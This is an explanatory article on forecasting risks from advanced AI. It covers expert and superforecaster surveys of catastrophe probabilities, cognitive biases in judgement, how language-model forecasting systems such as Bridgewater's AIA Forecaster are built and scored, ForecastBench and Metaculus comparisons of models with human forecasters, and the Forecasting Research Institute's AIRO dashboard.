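# Using AI systems to forecast and simulate risks from advanced AI

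## AI risk forecasts and the human errors they are meant to avoid

AI risk forecasting estimates how likely AI is to cause a given disaster, by what date, and how much the likelihood rises if the technology advances quickly. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work through surveys, tournaments and expert panels. Researchers have now begun to use large language models to estimate probabilities of catastrophe, fill in missing numbers in risk calculations, and play the companies and governments in simulated AI races. Much of the case for using these models rests on evidence that human judgement, which psychologists have studied for half a century, is poor in ways that matter for rare disasters.

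### One cyberattack, three methods

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey held in May and June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies. The survey asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. A cyberattack that did this much damage with the help of AI tools would be one example. The median expert answered 62%, and respondents counted cyberattacks among the most likely routes. The 62% is a forecast, meaning a probability given to an outcome before anyone knows what it will be. A good forecasting question comes with a rule for settling it later, a step forecasters call resolution.

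A risk model breaks the path from hazard to harm into steps and assigns a number to each. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, each has a 5% chance of getting into its target, and one break-in in 200 spreads far enough to do $100 billion of damage. The model then gives 20 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.005 such disasters a year, or about one every 200 years. This estimate is reliable only if the three inputs are, but people can debate each input separately and easily see that if AI doubles the attackers' 5% chance of success, the expected number of disasters also doubles.

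A simulation starts from a set of assumptions and works through what could happen next. For example, one player might control the attackers, another a bank's security staff, and a third the regulator. In each round, the players assess the situation and act, which changes the situation for the next round. Simulations can also use equations instead of players. If 30 out of 100 runs end in disaster, 30% is the rate of disaster under the starting assumptions. It doesn't establish the chance of disaster in the real world, because the assumptions need separate support. People can easily overlook this because all three methods can produce a percentage.

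### Scoring a forecast

Some forecasts about cyberattacks can soon be checked against actual outcomes. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the institute's median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the actual figure, but each forecast assumes a particular level of AI capability by 2030. At most one of the two assumptions will come true, so at least one of the forecasts can't be tested.

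The risk model's 5% figure for attackers is harder to check. No agency publishes it, many failed attempts go unnoticed, and the true value probably changes with every new AI system. It is a latent quantity, meaning that the calculation depends on it but no one can observe it directly. Experiments on test networks can narrow the range, but there is no date on which the answer will become known.

It may never be possible to score forecasts of human extinction usefully, because forecasts of a fraction of 1% and of 3% would both look reasonable if humanity survived, and nobody would be left to score them if it didn't. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have a milder version of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a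 RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, points out that AGI is a one-time event that had not yet occurred, so no forecaster had a track record of predicting it.

When outcomes are known, researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

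Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and states 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she states 95% instead, her expected score worsens to about 0.18.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that about 80% of the events she gave an 80% chance happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

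### How far people disagree

The best-known attempt to collect serious human forecasts of AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people chosen for an outstanding record on questions that have resolved. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians, where "catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and "extinction" that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive:

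| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' forecasts of extinction differ by a factor of about eight for 2100 and by a factor of 200 for 2030. The Brier score will hardly separate them. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009. Misjudging one election would change a forecaster's score by much more than that difference.

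*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in spring 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It found that after eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

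The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI surpassed humans, rather than how quickly AI would develop. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (sceptics 90%, concerned 88%). But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group pointed to what has tended to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. One of the best near-term test questions the participants could devise was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups when it resolves in 2030.

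More recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes the survey of May and June 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and of 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. For the smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion), the median forecast was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. So the superforecasters' scepticism in 2022 was about very large disasters and does not extend to all harm from AI.

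All the LEAP figures for 2100 are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The two groups were made up of different people and answered differently framed questions, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quotes a caution from the tournament report that about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard AI as a leading danger.

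Another panel produced much higher figures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which panelists make repeated anonymous estimates and see each other's arguments between rounds. The panel judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. PPC Land, a trade publication, gives a figure of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks alone. A lower threshold for catastrophe explains a good part of the difference. The study's threshold is more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026), while a catastrophe as LEAP defines it would kill about 800 million people.

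It probably does not explain everything. LEAP's experts gave the smaller harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying those medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031. That estimate covers AI harm of every kind, yet the Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single category, with the same money threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths.

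### Errors that psychologists can reproduce

These estimates depend so much on who answers and how the question is worded that it is worth examining how people arrive at them. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a chapter that reviews the relevant experiments, and five of the errors it covers come up often in arguments about AI.

The evidence for overconfidence is especially striking. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer to general-knowledge questions, such as total US egg production. Of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the range, compared with about 20 if people had been well calibrated. In a second experiment, a long explanation of calibration, with feedback, reduced the misses from 34% to 19%, which was still far too high. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known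 engineers gave ranges for the height at which an embankment would fail, each meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven missed. Yudkowsky gives himself as another example. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and by 2008 he called that statement "complete gibberish".

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates too close to the first number one sees. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

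Something similar may have happened with estimates of extinction risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that, in a public survey accompanying the 2022 tournament, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but guessed that it affected the tournament's participants less. Another reader suspected that the very unlikely examples printed beside the odds question mattered more than the format. Under either explanation, percentage estimates of extinction risk from the general public deserve very little weight.

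People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked subjects to estimate how often various causes kill. The subjects thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many, and that homicide killed more people than diabetes. In a follow-up study, the errors tracked what newspapers reported, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The heuristic could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. Yudkowsky thought people would underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody remembers one, but nearly everyone remembers a film about murderous robots, which could lead them to overestimate the risk from AI.

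Neglect of scale affects how much people care about a harm more than how likely they think it is. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88. A panel that rates the severity of disasters on a short scale may likewise give similar ratings to a million deaths and a billion.

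The conjunction error is the belief that a detailed story is more likely than one of its parts. When 88 undergraduates were told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about social justice as a student, 89% rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description cannot be more probable than the second. Professional analysts at a forecasting congress made the same error. One group gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983 than a separate group gave to the break in relations alone.

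People overrate the chance that many likely events will all happen and underrate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will. For example, seven independent events that each have a 90% chance will all occur only 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent events that each have a 10% chance will occur 52% of the time. AI scenarios tend to be long and vivid, so a single detailed path to catastrophe tends to look too probable. The total probability across all paths, including those nobody has written down, tends to look too small.

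So the list of errors cannot settle whether the superforecasters or the experts are closer to the truth. Yudkowsky stresses that people who learn about biases and look for them only in their opponents' arguments end up worse off than before. In the AI debate, each side can accuse the other of bias. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and suggest that people look for confirming evidence when the danger of an embarrassing score is remote. But one could as easily say that the sceptics are anchored to the fact that the world has not ended so far.

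### How well people predicted 2025

People have a mixed record on questions about AI that do resolve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents were not a neutral group. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Several questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems.

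| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
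| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts are good, and two are nearly exact. The least accurate is the one for Cybench, a benchmark relevant to the risk of cyberattacks.

Revenue was almost double the forecast, and anchoring may be part of the reason. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI doubts that this was the main cause. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion, while actual growth was about 4.8-fold.

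Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but these were the questions closest to catastrophic risk.

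The 2022 tournament did worse on AI, partly because its participants were looking further ahead. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the 38 tournament questions that had resolved, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk, so it is of little use in deciding whose extinction forecasts to believe. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation.

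### Why hand the work to machines

Human panels are also slow, and people get tired. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic spent 80 hours. A commenter on the tournament's announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for just one of the tournament's 172 questions, which was about pandemics. New events can also make a panel's answers out of date. Two days after the LEAP survey closed on June 10, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which was relevant to the survey's question about government restrictions.

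A language model answers in seconds, can draw on text about virology, banking and export controls, and does not get fatigued over a long series of questions. A researcher can also ask the same model the wheel-of-fortune question hundreds of times, changing only the number on the wheel and starting afresh each time so that earlier answers don't carry over, which is impossible with a human panel. An automated dashboard called AIRO already uses language models to estimate the probability of AI catastrophes.

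These models may repeat human errors found in their training text, which includes the newspapers that over-report homicide and the journalism that, as Yudkowsky complained in 2008, cites the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. It may well include the published medians of the tournaments described above. A model that has learned a lopsided association from such text can reproduce it on every question, and asking more often does not remove the error. The median of a human crowd gains accuracy because different people err in different directions, whereas a hundred answers from one model may all lean the same way.

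## How a language model forecasts an event, and how accurate it is

Questions about elections, prices and court rulings resolve within months, so we can learn fairly quickly from them whether a language model can forecast at all. A model on its own does badly on them because its knowledge stops at the date of its last training text. Developers therefore build a system around the model that searches the news, repeats the forecast several times and adjusts the result. The hedge fund Bridgewater has published unusual detail about one such system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which explains each stage and measures how much it improves the forecasts.

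### One question, from its wording to a probability

One test question was whether the ICE BofA US Corporate Index, which tracks the total return on US company bonds, would be higher on August 20, 2024 than on July 21. OpenAI's o3, the language model inside the system, had to answer as if it were still July 21.

Total return includes interest as well as price changes, so the index can rise in a month when bond prices fall slightly. A forecaster who reads the question as "will bond prices go up?" will start from the wrong probability.

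The system then searches for information. In earlier systems, the model wrote a few queries at the start and the software pasted the results into its prompt. The AIA Forecaster uses agents, which are language models that can take actions on their own. Each agent picks a query, reads the results and decides what to look up next, for as long as it finds searching useful.

The agent then estimates a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. In the published example, o3 estimated that this index or a close equivalent had risen in about 61% of months. It then adjusted for current conditions. Interest payments favoured a rise, and o3's initial estimate was 62%. But the Federal Reserve might keep rates high, and thin summer trading and political headlines might push bonds down. The agent's final forecast was a 60% chance of a rise, and the index rose.

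Another run on the same question could easily have ended at 50% or 70%, because language models generate text with some randomness. One agent may miss an article that another finds, or rely on a poor base rate. The system therefore runs ten agents independently and averages their answers. Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors. If one agent forecasts 40% and another 80%, and the event happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. Their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is better.

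Alur and colleagues tried having another model read all ten arguments and choose a final number, but this did worse than plain averaging because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They instead use a supervisor that looks for points on which the agents disagree, such as a base rate or a disputed fact, runs new searches to settle them, and proposes a revised probability. The system accepts the revision only if the supervisor rates its own confidence as high, and otherwise keeps the average.

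The table gives Brier scores on 498 forecasts from July 2024. The system made its forecasts later, with searches limited to material from before that date.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster without search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| After the supervisor's revision | 0.1125 |
| After statistical correction | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |
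| General public (median) | 0.1451 |

The final score is slightly better than the superforecasters', but the difference could easily be due to chance. The system was also tested on 1,610 harder forecasts from heavily traded prediction markets, which sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a crowd's probability. The system scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about two-thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not.

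Search made a much larger difference in a live test in August 2025. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

### Correcting for caution

The largest gain after averaging came from a line of arithmetic. Language models tend to hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. On whether the swimmer César Cielo would keep his 50-metre freestyle world record for another month, o3 calculated a chance above 99% of the record lasting any given week. It still shaved its final answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues suspect that post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers people, encourages this caution. Changing the instructions barely helped, so they applied a formula, a form of what statisticians call Platt scaling:

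p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73

Here p is the system's probability and p′ the corrected one. The formula raises the odds to the power a. If the ten agents and the supervisor had settled on 60% for the bond index, the odds would have been 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives about 2.02, which is a probability of 2.02/3.02, or about 67%. Because the index rose, the correction would have improved the score from 0.16 to 0.11. Had it fallen, the score would have worsened from 0.36 to 0.45. The correction therefore improves the average score for 60% forecasts only if the events happen more than about 63% of the time.

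The value √3 comes from earlier theoretical work. Bridgewater's team used it instead of fitting a value to the test questions, which would have made the method look more accurate than it is. √3 may not suit every model. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it skips this step because current models are broadly well calibrated.

The formula changes small probabilities by a much larger factor than middling ones. It turns a 1% chance into about 0.035%, or roughly 1 in 2,900. Differences this small barely affect the Brier score, so a good average score can't show whether the correction is right for rare disasters. Anyone estimating catastrophic risk with such a system should also ask for the uncorrected probability.

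### Learning from resolved questions

The steps so far leave the language model unchanged, but a developer can also train it to forecast. The developer usually gives the model a past question and the information available at the time, and has it write several arguments that each end in a probability. The developer then scores the probabilities against the known outcome and adjusts the model to make the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely.

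A forecast of 10% may have been right even if the event happens, so training needs many questions to average out luck. For a kind of disaster that has never occurred, every resolved example is a "no". A model trained on these examples can learn that low probabilities score well, but not how low they should be.

Developers can also try to improve forecasts without changing the model itself. The Hindustan Times describes start-ups that give their systems snapshots of old data, change the instructions or the sources, and rerun the same past question to see whether the forecast improves. People can't retry a question this way because they can't forget the outcome. The method works only if the data reveals nothing about the outcome, and search engines often return pages that have been updated since, which may reveal it.

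### How ForecastBench compares models with people

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids that problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Its benchmark, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), automatically gathers new questions every night. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Software generates dataset questions by filling in templates. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, and others concern share prices, economic statistics and facts recorded on Wikipedia. The institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks and gives AI teams 24 hours to answer it. A dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates from one week to ten years ahead.

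The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a set of 200 questions, with 20 assigned to each person. From about halfway through, they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The benchmark uses their median answer to each question. In the original results, the superforecasters scored 0.096, a survey of the public 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The superforecasters scored worse in Bridgewater's table because Bridgewater weighted every forecast equally, and dataset forecasts are harder and more numerous than market forecasts. ForecastBench gives the two types of question equal weight.

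Newer models answer entirely different questions from the superforecasters. One batch may be much easier than another, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, explains the adjustment for market questions. The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market price's score on the same questions, using the price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the resolved market questions from 2024, and the price scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. A model that scored 0.060 on an easier batch, where the price scored 0.077, would tie with them.

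This assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally impressive on any batch of questions. Dominus found that forecasters typically do better against the market when the price is near 50%, but adjusting for this barely changed the superforecasters' result. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and those 57 make up half of their overall score. I'd worry more about this small sample if the institute weren't planning new human forecasts.

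### From a clear gap to likely parity

In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best model by 0.017. The best model's score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 over the preceding year, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 was tied for first among models. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated the remaining gap with about a year of progress. They projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

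Parity with superforecasters seems to have come early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means roughly that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were 0.14 to 0.16.

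A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. Many of the 95% confidence intervals overlapped widely, and the institute concluded that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events with no long data series. More submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, with seventeen ahead of them on a preliminary leaderboard. The top three came from Torchcast, a company that combines commercial models with some it has trained itself.

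Few people expected AI to match superforecasters this soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey, published in February 2026, on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Matching the score is easier than clearly beating it, but even the superforecasters, whose median date was the earliest, seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

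### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to businesses and governments, disputes the comparison. It has a commercial stake in the answer, but several of its points are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, mainly objects that the benchmark compares improving models with forecasts people made two years earlier. Superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as news comes in, but the benchmark captures only a single round. The article also says they worked largely alone, which is only partly fair because there was a group stage halfway through. The comparison does favour people in one respect, because it sets a single model against a crowd's median rather than against one superforecaster, as a reader of a Forecasting Research Institute announcement objected.

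Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that sports databases and climate records provide much of the answer to both, while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Superforecasters in the February survey added that the institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually beat a fixed score by luck.

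A model can also copy the market's forecast. Forecasters on the benchmark see a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The Brier Index, a scale introduced in March 2026, gives constant guesses of 50% a score of 50 and perfect foresight a score of 100. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's best system.

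Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both passed the ordinary significance test for a single comparison. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so copying those prices can't explain a difference between them and the machines.

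The index is misleading for comparisons over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on market questions in April, against 75.8 for the best AI. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 because the pool of questions used to set the scale had changed, while their forecasts and adjusted score had stayed the same.

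For forecasts of AI risk, how well models do without a good market price to start from matters more. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the search tools of the top entries, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, close to the score for guessing. Search can make up for a missing price. On the 76 market questions in Bridgewater's test, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without seeing prices, while the prices themselves scored 0.096 (lower is better). But traders and journalists had written plenty about those questions, and there may be far less to find about a catastrophe in 2045.

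The institute had conceded part of this in its July article, before Good Judgment published. It wrote that the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new superforecaster round and updated dataset questions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that another one-time comparison would also go out of date, and wants a contest in which people and machines keep updating their forecasts on questions from real decision-makers. Until results from the new round appear, the claim of parity on ForecastBench depends on forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024.

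### Contests against people who are still forecasting

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a regular contest that doesn't have this weakness. It chooses ten professional forecasters, who answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, during the same season. Metaculus then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won.

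| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professional forecasters clearly beat the bots in three of the first four seasons. In spring 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, Metaculus gave a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap in scores, which includes a draw. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap, also indistinguishable from zero, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Good Judgment wrote in its July article that Metaculus's professionals had won every season "by a large margin", but the two 2026 seasons do not support that claim.

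On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to anyone, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been aboard a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours, by his own estimate, for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

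This followed an earlier success in the spring cup, where a system from Preseen, a forecasting company de Neufville works with, came third (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). But the cup is a limited test of skill. The world's best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the questions look at most about four months ahead. The scoring rewards forecasts that stay closest to the truth for longest, so a program that can recheck the news at any hour has an advantage that has little to do with judgement.

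### When news makes a forecast worse

Giving a model more information doesn't always improve its forecasts. In ForecastBench's first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 with market prices and slightly worse, 0.127, when it also received news articles (lower is better). With better search, news now clearly helps on average, but an article can still mislead a model in several ways.

For example, another ForecastBench question concerned the chance that, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country. Suppose an agent finds a report that unnamed officials suspect AI was involved in a power cut, and it gives this rumour too much weight by treating it as nearly confirmed. Averaging the ten agents' forecasts won't correct the error if all of them have read the same report. Bridgewater's supervisor checks the agents'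 factual claims, which is one of the more useful things it does.

The agent may also forecast a different event from the one the question defines. Evidence that criminals are increasingly using AI helps predict whether attacks will happen, but the question also requires a billion dollars of damage, a G20 country and broad agreement about the cause. Each condition lowers the probability. An agent that collects twenty articles on AI-assisted hacking can produce a good forecast of whether attacks will happen without accounting for these conditions. In the bond example, o3 made a mild substitution of this kind when it took its base rate from the index "or close analogues".

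Favouring recent news is harder to detect, because new information often should change a forecast, and the mistake is changing it more than the news justifies. In the bond example, o3's output listed election and geopolitical headlines among the reasons for lowering its estimate, although the 61% base rate already included many months with worrying headlines. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right, whereas a model that relied on market prices would have shifted with the market.

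These errors are especially likely with AI risk because there is a lot of news about it, much of that news is speculation about what a company or model might do, and terms such as "AGI" and "catastrophe" change meaning from one article to the next.

### How much of this concerns AI or rare disasters

Half of the questions in each current ForecastBench round are dataset questions on subjects such as protests, share prices and exchange rates. Questions on AI or rare harms therefore have to come almost entirely from the market half, which also covers sport, elections and whatever else people bet on. Some do appear, such as the cyberattack question, but the overall score mainly measures skill on other subjects. About half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means the crowd is already nearly certain of the outcome. Good Judgment adds that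 the questions resolved so far tend to have short horizons.

Many forecasts of AI risk are also conditional, like the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress, and models have been weaker at relating events to one another. In the 2024 results, Karger and colleagues asked models for the chances that both, only one, or neither of two events would happen. The best model scored 0.130, where lower is better. Multiplying the superforecasters' separate probabilities, as if the events were independent, scored 0.076.

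Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that the institute had tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. People at the institute told the post's author that models had probably improved since but were still behind the top superforecasters, and that they were preparing a new experiment to measure the gap.

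## An automated dashboard of catastrophe probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute is already using language models on conditional questions, before the results of that experiment are known. On September 11, 2026, it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts for dates from six months ahead to 2100. Four language models make all the forecasts, some of which are conditional on how fast AI advances. To justify taking the forecasts seriously, the institute cites AI's parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which it says gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be state of the art.

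### How AIRO arrives at a number

The dashboard uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with only one from each model family, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the post that announced the dashboard. The ECI is Epoch AI's measure of a model's general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

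Two companies supplied every model in the ensemble, and models from the same company may well share mistakes. A high ECI score also doesn't show that a model forecasts well. Some of the best ForecastBench results came from systems that companies built specifically for forecasting, although Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind.

AIRO runs every week. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the project's main page, each model does its own research, like the agents in Bridgewater's system, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and key sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts separately, along with the unweighted median across models.

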